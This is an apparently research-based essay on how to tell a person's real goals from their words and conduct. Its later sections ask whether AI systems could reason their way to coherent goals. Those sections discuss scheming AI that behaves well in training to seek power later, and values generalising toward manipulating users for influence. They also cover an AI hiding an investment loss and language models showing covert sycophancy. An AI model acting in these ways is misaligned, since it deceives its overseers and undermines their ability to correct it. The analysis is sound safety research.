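Exemplars, organ donors and frontline fighters have all already acted, so studying them reveals little about how often commitment to a cause leads to action. Every exemplar may feel united with a cause, but so might thousands of people who did not act. The problem is worse when the act is rare. About 258 Americans gave a kidney to a stranger in 2017, or roughly one adult in a million. Even if a trait made people ten times as likely to donate, 99,999 in 100,000 of those who had it would not have donated that year.

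Many exemplars also say they had no choice, or, like the altruists in Rhoads and colleagues' research, that anyone would have done the same. A drive may have moved them, but people following a settled plan should also feel this way, since the plan's purpose is to stop them from reopening the question. We can't tell which explanation is right from their memories, particularly decades later.

In 1964, civil rights groups recruited students to spend the summer in Mississippi registering Black voters, and three civil rights workers were murdered there in June. The sociologist Doug McAdam later found the applications of 720 volunteers who went and 239 who withdrew after being accepted. Both groups had explained in their applications why they wanted to go, and both strongly supported the cause. Those who went had more experience of activism, belonged to more political organizations and had more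 close friends who were going.

Three-quarters of those accepted went despite the danger, which is impressive evidence that people act on their convictions. But they differed from those who didn't go mostly in their experience and their friends. This fits the partial view, although experience and friends may themselves have been signs of a deeper commitment that the applications didn't capture.

A full test would have to begin before anyone had acted. Rhoads and colleagues estimate that they would need to measure hundreds of thousands or even millions of people and follow them for at least ten years, until a few did something extraordinary. A cheaper study would begin with people who have just taken up a cause, such as new seminarians, new pledgers and people who have asked to donate a kidney, and with similar people who haven't. Researchers would measure their temperament, income and friendships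 at the start, then use donation receipts and other records to follow everyone, including those who quit. If projects govern conduct, people who profess a cause should give up more for it than equally unselfish people who don't, and should keep doing so when their friends leave. If temperament explains the sacrifice, professing the cause should make little difference.

Giving What We Can could also run its own experiment by offering a random half of applicants the trial pledge first and the other half the lifetime pledge immediately. It would then have to compare how much everyone in each group gave over the following years, including those who never took the lifetime pledge after the trial. If the trial group gave more, practice probably strengthens the commitment. If both groups gave the same amount, the trial mostly reveals who was going to keep giving anyway.

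## Which goal is real when words and conduct disagree

Even a complete record of what people do wouldn't settle every dispute about what they want. Clara says she is a vegetarian because she objects to killing animals. About twice a month, usually after a long day, she orders a burger, enjoys it and regrets it the next morning. Her brother thinks she is a vegetarian who sometimes slips, while her flatmate thinks she is someone who eats a little meat and likes to feel bad about it.

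Some of this disagreement may be about facts. If the flatmate expects Clara to eat more burgers when she travels alone, the flatmate and the brother could check her receipts. But suppose they agree about every meal she has eaten, how she felt afterwards and what she would do in any situation they can think of. The brother can still say she really wants to give up meat, and the flatmate can deny it. No experiment could settle this, because they disagree about what makes a goal someone's real goal.

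### What she chooses

Many economists would look at what Clara chooses rather than what she says. People often misreport their motives, and Clara can state a goal without giving anything up, but when she orders dinner she has to give up one thing to get another. If she eats three meals a day, about 98% of her meals contain no meat. An economist can make her choices consistent, as the weak axiom requires, by treating a burger after a long day as a different good from a burger at any other time. On this account, she wants meat on some hard days, and she always chooses the meal she wants.

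The trouble is that Tom, who has no objection to meat and eats a burger twice a month for variety, could make exactly the same choices. To tell them apart, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) would look at how they choose between menus. If people simply take the best item on a menu, adding an item can never make the menu worse. But Clara might prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves burgers:

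{salad} ≻ {salad, burger}

She prefers the menu on the left, and Tom has no reason to, so her choice of restaurant reveals a conflict that her meals alone do not. But if she picks the salad restaurant on Monday and orders a burger somewhere else on Friday, her choices support opposite conclusions about what she really wants, and we need some other reason to trust one over the other.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected in "Rational Fools" (1977) that economists use the word "preference" for too many things. He describes two boys with a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got the small one.

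The boy with the large apple assumes that anyone who would choose the small one must be happy to have it. But his friend would have chosen the small one out of what Sen calls commitment, which means choosing something one expects to be worse for oneself than an available alternative. Sen contrasts this with sympathy, where other people's welfare affects one's own. Clara's receipts would look the same whether she usually avoids burgers out of sympathy or commitment. If thinking about slaughterhouses upsets her, she is acting from sympathy and may well be happier with the salad. If she would enjoy the burger more but thinks eating it is wrong, she is acting from commitment.

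In "How Are Preferences Revealed?" (2008), John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian say that choices are less likely to show what is in a person's interest when people choose passively, when the choice is complicated, when they have little experience of it, when someone is marketing to them, and when the benefits and drawbacks come at different times. At one American company, for example, about half of recent hires joined the retirement savings plan when they had to sign up, but 86% of later hires were in it when the company enrolled everyone who didn't opt out. The later hires are unlikely to have cared so much more about old age.

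Clara knows burgers well and actively chooses to order them, so most of these conditions don't apply to her. But she enjoys the burger on Friday and regrets it on Saturday, which is some reason to doubt that Friday's choice serves her interests.

### What she endorses

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would ask which of her desires Clara wants to act on. In a 1971 paper, he used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of two drug addicts who both want the drug and want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the second desire, while the other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire prevails. Clara is like the unwilling addict. On Frankfurt's account, her wish to avoid meat is more truly her own, even while she is eating the burger. This explains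 why she feels that something got the better of her and Tom doesn't.

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asks why second-order volitions should have this authority. They are desires too, so they only add to the desires in conflict. Clara might be so tired of feeling guilty that she wishes she didn't want her vegetarian side to win. If higher-order desires always count for more, this wish should overrule the one below it, and a still higher one could overrule that. Frankfurt replies that the series ends when a person identifies decisively with one of their desires. Watson thinks this is arbitrary if it just means refusing to go any higher. If it means making a commitment, the commitment is what matters and the orders of desire are unnecessary.

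He himself thinks Clara's real aims are her values, the principles and ends she would defend in a calm moment without deceiving herself. He says people usually decide what to do by asking which action is most worth doing, not which desire to act on. Clara may have become a vegetarian by reading about farms and concluding that eating animals is wrong, without thinking about her own desires.

Watson argues that people can want something without valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby without thinking that the urge gives her even a small reason to do it. He also contrasts two men who give up sex. One thinks sex is good but celibacy better, so he loses something by abstaining, while the other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss. Clara could similarly think that the pleasure of a burger is good but not worth an animal's life, or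 that it counts for nothing.

Clara's regret doesn't prove that she values vegetarianism, though. Watson points out that people can feel guilty about things they see nothing wrong with, such as getting divorced, because of how they grew up. If Clara's parents raised her as a vegetarian and she no longer believes their reasons, her guilt may be only a habit. Watson also thinks that if she were never inclined to act on a supposed value, that would be evidence against her having it. He calls it "something of a fiction" that most people have a coherent life plan, although he thinks everyone has some long-term aims they are willing to defend.

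Watson's account has a problem similar to Frankfurt's, because people can judge one thing best and wholeheartedly choose another. He accepted this in a 1987 paper. Clara might think a strict diet is best, yet feel that she wants to be the person who goes out for burgers with friends.

### When the principle is worse than the conduct

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly raises a more serious difficulty in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), using Mark Twain's character Huckleberry Finn. Huck is traveling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of his town and believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting for runaways, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has been weak and bad.

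If reflective endorsement decides which goal is real, Huck really wants to return Jim to slavery and his friendship gets in the way. Arpaly disagrees. In her view, Huck has come to see Jim during the journey as a person much like himself, and this moves him, although he never turns it into a principle. She thinks he deserves credit for responding to a good moral reason, even though he doesn't believe it is one.

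Arpaly gives a less dramatic example in a paper from 2000. Emily has always thought she should get a doctorate in chemistry, but in graduate school she becomes restless and sad. Her feelings are a response to good reasons for leaving, given what she is like and what she wants, though she hasn't recognized them as reasons. If she quits while still believing she ought to stay, she acts against her judgment, but she may be acting more sensibly than if she followed it.

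So we can't assume the reflective part of a person is wiser than the rest. When Clara eats burgers, she could also be responding to a good reason she hasn't acknowledged, for instance if her diet were leaving her short of iron. If she just likes the taste, her case is less like Huck's.

### The whole pattern

Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, doubts that there has to be a yes-or-no answer to whether someone believes what they profess. His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment than when other students do. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say that Juliet believes in racial equality or that she doesn't, because she is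 somewhere in between. Similarly, the most accurate way to describe a computer that crashes only after a print job is to say when it crashes, rather than call it stable or unstable.

*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) extends this to wanting and valuing: "to have an attitude is, at root, to live a certain way." People who value their marriage say so, but they also work through disagreements without resentment and don't seriously consider affairs. By this standard Clara is close to being a committed vegetarian. She cooks without meat, argues for vegetarianism and feels bad when she lapses, but on some Fridays she looks forward to a burger all afternoon. The best short answer to whether she really wants to give up meat is that she mostly does.

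We may be unable to describe Clara's overall attitude if we say that her goal changes, so that she wants to avoid meat on most days and to eat it on those Fridays. This view might seem simpler, and Ainslie's account of temptation suggests something like it, but Schwitzgebel objects to a similar view of belief for this reason. We should still be able to say something about what Juliet believes about race when she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about it. Schwitzgebel also rejects saying that she holds both beliefs, because this is confusing until we explain in which respects she holds each, and that explanation is enough by itself.

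His case for the in-between answer is partly practical. He argues that if our sincere judgments settled what we believe, it would be too easy to think well of ourselves. He says he values family over work, yet he leaves for work early, comes home late and thinks about philosophy on vacation. When his wife asks whether he really believes that family is more important, he thinks the best answer is "kind of".

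A weakness of this approach is that describing a pattern doesn't explain it. Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial, meaning that it identifies an attitude with the pattern rather than with whatever produces it. Two people could follow nearly the same pattern for different reasons, and someone who wanted to help Clara keep to her diet would need to know her reasons.

### Beliefs and automatic responses

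*Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2007) offers a kind of explanation. Visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon floor believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many still feel afraid and hang back. Gendler says they have an alief that they are in danger. An alief is an impression, a feeling and a readiness to act that occur together automatically when something in a person's surroundings or thoughts triggers them.

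An alief can conflict with a belief that the person neither doubts nor has forgotten. On a trip, Gendler borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home. While explaining this to him, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. In a study by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labeled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were still reluctant to eat from the bottle labeled as cyanide. In a follow-up, people were reluctant even when the label read "not sodium cyanide."

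On Gendler's view, Juliet believes in equality but has racist aliefs, so there is no need to attribute an in-between belief to her. Schwitzgebel replies that the mind doesn't divide so neatly, because habits often respond to evidence and considered opinions often don't. For example, someone who starts parking in a new lot soon heads there without thinking. Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. *Alief or belief?* suggests deciding case by case, since someone with a phobia of heights may need a different explanation from someone who merely hesitates on a glass walkway.

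This last suggestion seems right for Clara. If she takes a sausage roll from a passing tray and is chewing before she notices, an automatic response explains it well. It doesn't explain what she does on Fridays, when she picks a restaurant, waits for a table and reads the menu. Gendler's concept is also mainly about how things strike people, not what they want. In a footnote, she suggests the name "cesire" for a counterpart to desire, but leaves open what it would be.

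### Whichever side the observer likes

Clara's brother and flatmate may not be using any of these criteria. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied what people count as someone's "true self", the person they are deep down. In one study, 130 people read about characters who had changed, for example from a neglectful father into a caring one, or the reverse. Participants tended to say that changes for the better came from the true self and changes for the worse from a "surface self" that had learned from society. In another study, liberals and conservatives were each more likely to see the true self in changes that fit their own politics.

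In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans and found both effects. Whether the change was good or bad accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers to the main question, leaving other factors aside, compared with 39% in the original. The effect of politics was far larger, at 35% compared with 4%.

The closest case to Clara's is a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. *The True Self* (Strohminger, Knobe and Newman) reports that liberals see the attraction as part of his true self and conservatives don't. When the man instead approves of same-sex couples but feels repelled by them, many people say that both reactions belong to his true self. The general tendency to see the true self as good also appears in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity.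 *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2015) reports that observers' moral views also affect what they think a person values and whether they think the person has shown weakness of will.

If the same is true of meat, Clara's brother probably disapproves of eating it and her flatmate probably doesn't. Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction. What people count as part of it depends on their own values. Evidence hardly affects their belief in it, since they think even thoroughly unpleasant people are good deep down.

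This is a good reason to distrust anyone's sense of who Clara is deep down, but some versions of the question may still have answers. Soccer fans disagree about penalties according to which team they support, yet the rules define what a foul is. Similarly, a meat eater and a vegan could find the same answer, despite their different values, to what Clara would defend in a calm moment or how often she would choose a restaurant without burgers.

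The experiments cast more doubt on the arguments for each criterion, because those arguments depend on readers' reactions to examples. Most readers today think slavery is evil, so they are likely to see Huck's kindness as his real self whatever theory they hold. One way to check for this bias is to apply the same criterion to Juliet, whose principles, unlike Huck's, are better than her feelings.

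| What decides | Clara | Huck | Juliet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | Wants meat now and then | Wants to protect Jim | Thinks less of Black students |
| Reflective endorsement | Wants to give up meat | Wants to turn Jim in | Believes in equality |
| The whole pattern | Mostly wants to give up meat | In between | In between |

Someone who says that Huck's real self is his kindness and Juliet's is her belief in equality is choosing the better side of each person, as the participants in these experiments did. That person isn't applying any row of the table consistently.

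### Prediction, blame and welfare

Clara's brother and flatmate would do better to say what they want to know about her. If they want to predict what she will do, they should consider the whole pattern of what she buys, feels and avoids. Her receipts are the best guide to next month's meals, but they are little help in predicting what she would do if she moved to a new city or could vote to ban factory farming. For that, it helps to know that, unlike Tom, she feels regret and avoids restaurants that serve burgers. If they only want to know which side she would take in an argument, what she endorses is enough. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Two roles for belief attribution* (2017) makes a similar distinction between predicting what people will say and predicting what they will do.

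Arpaly's approach works best for deciding whether to blame Clara, because it focuses on what moved her when she acted. Huck deserves credit for protecting Jim even though his principles were bad, so Clara can't earn much credit just by having good ones. Her blame depends on how much she cares about the animals and whether this influences her when she orders. If she ate the sausage roll without noticing, she deserves little blame. Her principles matter more if the charge is hypocrisy. She is sincere about what she thinks is right, but she is lying if she tells people that she never eats meat.

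To judge what is good for her, it is usually best to start from what she would endorse after calm reflection. A friend has more reason to trust the judgment she returns to every Saturday than the one she makes when she is tired on a Friday. But her judgment about meat concerns animals as well as her own good. As Sen's idea of commitment implies, she may be right to give up burgers for the animals' sake even if doing so leaves her slightly worse off. She may also be wrong about what suits her, as Emily was about chemistry. If she kept strictly to the diet for five years and became steadily unhappier because of it, that would be good evidence that it was bad for her, but not that she was wrong about animals.

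## What human reflection suggests about coherent goals in AI

Clara was probably born with a liking for rich food, but reading about farms gave her an aim that conflicts with it. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI see people like her as a precedent. If people can reason their way from inherited drives to goals that evolution never favored, an AI system might reason its way from habits learned in training to goals its developers never chose.

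### From many drives to one goal

The argument has six steps:

1. Evolution favored people who left descendants, but it gave them many separate drives, such as hunger, sexual desire and affection for their children, instead of the single goal of leaving descendants.
2. People can reflect on what they want, notice conflicts and try to resolve them.
3. By reflecting, some people have come to pursue one overarching, long-term goal that evolution never selected for, such as increasing the welfare of everyone who will ever live.
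4. Training resembles evolution. It strengthens whatever makes an AI system perform well, which may leave the system with a tangle of habits and impulses.
5. Capable AI systems will also reflect on what they want.
6. They may therefore come to pursue coherent goals that nobody trained them to have, meaning goals consistent and stable enough to predict their behavior across many situations.

Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, thinks that ambitious research requires this kind of reflection. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Holden Karnofsky's 2023 summary of his exchange with Soares, explains why. When researchers' instructions run out, they have to ask what they are trying to achieve, and the answer may change their aims. Soares is about 85% confident that training an AI to do such research would be dangerous by default. Karnofsky thinks this is possible but much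 less likely, at least with some kinds of training.

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) is most concerned about scheming, which means performing well in training to gain power later. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) breaks the idea that AI systems scheme into several claims, including that they have goals that diverge from people's, tend to pursue those goals without being asked, and know enough to hide them. The human analogy mainly supports the claim that their goals diverge from people's.

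Coherent long-term goals matter because a schemer has to wait for a chance to seek power. A system that cares only about solving the math problem in front of it gains nothing from having power next year, but one that wants as many problems as possible solved over the next century has a reason to behave well now, so that its developers don't change its goal, and to seek power later. Carlsmith argues that a very wide variety of long-term goals could provide this reason. Assuming that a somewhat better-than-human system is coherently goal-directed and understands its own situation, he estimates about a 25% chance that training it by standard methods on long, realistic tasks would produce a system that schemes to a substantial degree.

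### How reflection might unify values

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes one way that values could become coherent. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to see them as examples or special cases of a simpler, broader value. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they recast Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Just as a new theory in physics has to balance simplicity against fitting the data, a new value has to balance simplicity against preserving what the agent already cares about, which Ngo calls conservatism.

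Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only because it usually makes people better off, and then start lying whenever that seems useful. Utilitarianism gives clear answers where older rules conflict, but it has implications most people find hard to accept. Ngo thinks it therefore attracts mainly people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

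An AI might learn in training to value appearing trustworthy and forming emotional connections with users. It could then recast both as ways of gaining influence over people, and look for other ways to gain it. Ngo says that this kind of systematization isn't always bad, and he describes an opposite process in which values become narrower. For example, a person who sets out to do good in general may end up caring mostly about one cause. In an AI, this narrowing could work against scheming. If a hidden goal rarely affects what the system does, a simpler system without that goal might perform just as well, so further training might remove the goal.

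A commenter on Ngo's essay asks why an agent would replace its values. The commenter argues that if an agent cares about honesty and loyalty for their own sake, a principle that summarizes them may save time but gives the agent no reason to stop caring about them. Ngo answers that the old values are often too vague to settle what counts as lying, or what to do when loyalty seems to require a lie. He expects capable minds to correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. The commenter replies that people with conflicting rules hesitate and then pick one. Research on compartmentalization gives the commenter some support, since people can leave conflicts unresolved for years.

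Ngo himself warns against generalizing from human moral values. He thinks people feel the strongest urge to systematize their morality, and rarely try to systematize their tastes in food. He also expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people about systematizing their values, because human brains are smaller than artificial neural networks and learn from less data, so they need simple values more.

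### Clean and messy goals

We can imagine a mind with a slot for a goal and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever goal is in the slot. *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of Carlsmith's report, calls a system like this clean. In a messy system, goals, beliefs, skills and habits are so mixed together that it is hard to change the goal without changing the rest.

He suspects that humans are "somewhere in the middle." People can work out how to do a new task, often decently on the first try. But someone may also have no desire for a cookie until they walk past the jar and find themselves reaching in.

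Carlsmith illustrates why this matters with two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money, but he loves doing the farm's tasks as efficiently as possible. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will be gentler when he pushes animals into cages, and his horror will distract him. A messy schemer might have Bob's problem, because it would be doing its tasks for the sake of something else. If it did them slightly worse, training would tend to weaken whatever made it scheme.

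Carlsmith points out that many people perform well for ulterior reasons, including spies who work for governments they despise. But he suggests tentatively that scheming may require cleaner goals than other behavior. A helpful assistant can rely largely on good habits, while a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will bring it power, and be ready to stop when that is no longer true. Spies show that a partly messy mind can manage this, though they may be unusual people.

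### Pseudo-agents and hard tasks

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that useful AI systems need very coherent goals. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), her critique of arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, starts from the idea of a utility maximizer, which always does whatever best serves one consistent ranking of outcomes. No physical system could do all the computation this requires, so Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes toward a goal without being a utility maximizer. She says that people are pseudo-agents at best.

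She thinks there may also be many useful weak pseudo-agents, which are even less like utility maximizers than people are. For example, a household robot might run on a huge number of reflexes such as "if body is in hallway, move North." It could reliably tidy a house without ever looking for new ways to do it or trying to become more coherent.

Trying to become coherent might not work, either. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it ranks oranges and pears, so it decides to value them equally. But its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, yet likes bananas as much as oranges and oranges as much as pears. She guesses that such failures are rarer than successful corrections, but isn't sure.

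Jenner and Treutlein (2022) say in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that the danger depends on how hard the task is. They accept that a system could drive a car safely without being dangerous. But a system that reliably does something all of humanity can't do must, almost by definition, find new ways of doing it. They expect most of these ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people, whether or not the system is a utility maximizer.

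This is a good answer to Grace for tasks such as winning an election against an equally capable AI. It is less convincing for mathematics, where a system can find a new proof without gaining control over anything outside the argument. So a task's difficulty alone doesn't show that doing it is dangerous. The danger also depends on what the system has to influence to succeed.

### Checking the argument against the human record

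The claim that people started with many separate drives is well supported. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces human values to mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations. It concludes that no single utility function could replace them. If so, people would also find it hard to unify their values completely through reflection.

Writers disagree more about whether people's goals have departed from what evolution favored. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that old noble families cared about bloodlines and that "be fruitful and multiply" is an old idea. A participant in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* answers that people obviously don't spread their genes as widely as they could, and often know it. Soares and his coauthor Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly write that people would rather love a few children than spend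 all their time in sperm or egg donor clinics (*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Both sides could be partly right, since people can care deeply about having children without trying to have as many as possible. The argument about AI requires only that some people have departed from what evolution favored, and priests who keep a vow of celibacy seem to have done so.

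There is much less evidence that reflection unifies people's goals. Ethics professors follow their own principles about as well as other professors do, and the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affects which principles they endorse. Most people's political opinions are only loosely connected. Some people accept a unified theory such as utilitarianism, but they may not live by it. Many people who pledge a tenth of their income to charity don't seem to keep it up, and even those who do may live much as before on the rest.

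Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the human example himself. Some people show little inclination to reflect systematically, and people don't seem to need it to do other difficult mental work well. And reflective people often choose short-term goals. Bratman's theory of planning suggests one reason capable agents might not reconsider their main goals. Ruth gets through medical school partly because she doesn't keep asking whether to become a doctor. Soares could still be right about original research, where no existing plan settles what to do next, but a scientist can question the purpose of an experiment without reconsidering their life goals.

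Grace thinks that even one person might reach different values depending on arbitrary features of how they reflected. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy partly to a thought they had at about age six, and who doubt that they would inevitably have had the same thought on another day. This is a good reason to think that developers can't predict where an AI's reflection would lead, but not a reason to expect it to end in a single goal.

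Good behavior after training doesn't show that a model's values are stable either. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* points out that researchers who call a model better aligned usually mean that it is friendly more often, not that it would still be friendly after reflecting on its values for a long time. Tim Hua's *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* proposes measuring how such reflection affects language models, though Hua doesn't think it is a real problem in current ones.

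### Where AI differs from people

Even a complete account of human reflection might be a poor guide to AI. Natural selection didn't reward people for describing their motives accurately, and if Trivers is right, it favored some flattering mistakes. But developers can reward accuracy, and Ngo imagines training that rewards a system for correctly describing its intentions before it starts a task. The gap between what such a system says and what it does might be much smaller than it is in people.

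Rewarding an AI system when its conduct matches its stated goals would make those goals more informative, but it could also make them more coherent. Ngo suggests that the system might come to favor intentions it can describe and justify quickly, which would push it toward simpler values. Developers can reward only the matches they can check, so a system might learn to make its words fit its conduct where they can see it and behave differently elsewhere.

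Another difference is that people can't reason away their bodily drives. A hunger striker may refuse food for weeks and still be hungry, and a vow of celibacy doesn't remove sexual desire. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI able to modify itself might remove an impulse such as curiosity once it could calculate which questions were worth investigating. If so, AI systems could become more unified than people ever have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by contrast, argues that AI places no value on its own survival or growth, because it never had to keep a body alive, and that it gets its goals from its users. AI would then lack one source of human rivalry, but the paper accepts that it might still adopt harmful subgoals to do what a user asked.

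An agent doesn't need fully coherent goals to seek power. Carlsmith says messiness is quite compatible with power-seeking: "witness, for example, humans." In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad draws a more reassuring lesson from people. Most seek some money or power, but few would rob a bank, and very few want to rule the world. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

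Having several goals can therefore restrain an agent, but only if some of them give it a reason to hold back. An AI that wanted only money, influence and more computers would have no such reason. Thorstad thinks language models' grasp of morality makes extreme misalignment less likely. But many people who understand morality well act against it, so it matters how much a model's moral understanding affects what it does.

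### If unified goals are mostly stories

On the story view, a utilitarian might take a job for its prestige and sincerely describe it as the best way to increase welfare. If most cases are like this, human reflection produces unified descriptions more often than unified goals, so the main example used in the argument about AI doesn't support it.

Carlsmith's estimate gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future system will be coherently goal-directed and understand its situation. If only such a system can scheme, Carlsmith's 25% implies a 20% chance of scheming. If the human record persuaded this person to lower the 80% to 40%, the chance of scheming would fall to 10%, which is still a serious risk. The human record should lower the 80% only so far, because developers could create coherent long-term goals without any reflection by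 deliberately training systems to pursue them.

If AI systems resemble people as the story view describes them, a system could sincerely report harmless goals and act on other motives. Asking about its goals would then tell developers little, even if it never tried to deceive anyone. A system can also do harm without any goal that unifies its behavior. For example, one that manages a company's investments might hide a loss because its supervisors had rewarded good news, and later take a reckless risk because similar risks had paid off before.

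## What AI systems say they prefer and what they do

Developers can ask an AI system what it prefers, watch what it chooses, and repeat the test thousands of times with one word changed, so they don't have to guess its goals from human psychology. No psychologist could repeat a test that way with Ruth or Clara. Most of this research is on language models, the systems behind chatbots. A preference here means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the system feels anything.

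### Rankings that fit together

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot. The researchers checked the answers for cycles, which are circular preferences like those of Grace's imagined agent with its fruit. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle was below 1%, so a single ranking predicted most of their choices.

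Some of the rankings are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, like the one Ainslie uses to explain human temptation.

But these are mostly stated preferences. The model answers "A" or "B", and the outcome it picks doesn't happen. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time, but these choices were hypothetical too.

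### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models from ten companies pairs of tasks and required each model to start work on whichever task it picked.

In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. Half of the task types were tedious, such as alphabetizing words or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and half were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both required the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

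Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but a model trained to be accurate might choose the short list because it leaves less room for mistakes. The tedious tasks all had checkable answers, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same sense. Researchers could test this explanation with a task that is tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out one word many times.

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most questions came from the website Quora, but 20 were what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. To write these, they first let models produce anything, then worked out questions that would lead to similar answers. When the models could write about anything, 84% of their 400 essays were contemplative, often on memory or attention. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to any other kind. Models also preferred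 explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments.

They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Wang and colleagues measured this at −310 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

P is the chance of choosing an option rated d points above the alternative. With d = −310, a model would choose the awkward question over an otherwise similar one with a more welcome answer about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user. But whether the label applies depends on which questions count as awkward, and the models that judged this agreed only moderately.

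The third experiment used professional tasks from 44 occupations. Scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest, though models differed more on jobs than on questions.

More capable models had stronger preferences in both the second and third experiments. They also had fewer cycles among their choices of questions (r = −.67 between capability and cycles). Part of this pattern came from weaker models that tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was still −.60 for questions but only −.25 for professional tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance.

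This is better evidence than a survey, but it isn't quite what economists mean by a costly choice. Someone who picks a dull job loses an afternoon they could have spent on something else, while nobody knows whether a model loses anything by alphabetizing 160 words.

### Mismatches, and how to count them

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) looked directly for a gap between what models say and what they do. They asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. For each value, they then had the models choose between an action that expressed it and one that went against it. One model rejected social power as a value at work in India, then chose to make decisions for the team and enforce its own deadlines.

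Answers and actions didn't match 14–19% of the time, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues call this misalignment substantial, but the answers and actions matched more often than they would have by chance. About 70–80% of responses were "agree". A model that agreed at random three-quarters of the time on both tasks would give matching responses 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), whereas these models did so at least 80% of the time. The "actions" were also multiple-choice answers, so the study compared two kinds of statement.

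The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values through abstract questions, then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When models had to pick a side every time, one large model's two rankings correlated at about .2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about .7, because the first ranking no longer included choices it had made only when forced. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they declined so often that few choices remained to rank.

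A low correlation in that last case isn't evidence of hypocrisy. Someone who says that the choice between honesty and loyalty "depends", and still says so when a friend asks them to lie, is being consistent but doesn't rank one above the other.

AI systems can also be wrong about their reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked systems to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software that differed on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model, fitted to each system's earlier choices, predicted 80.4% of its new ones. But the systems named the attribute that best explained the predicted choice only 61.0% of the time.

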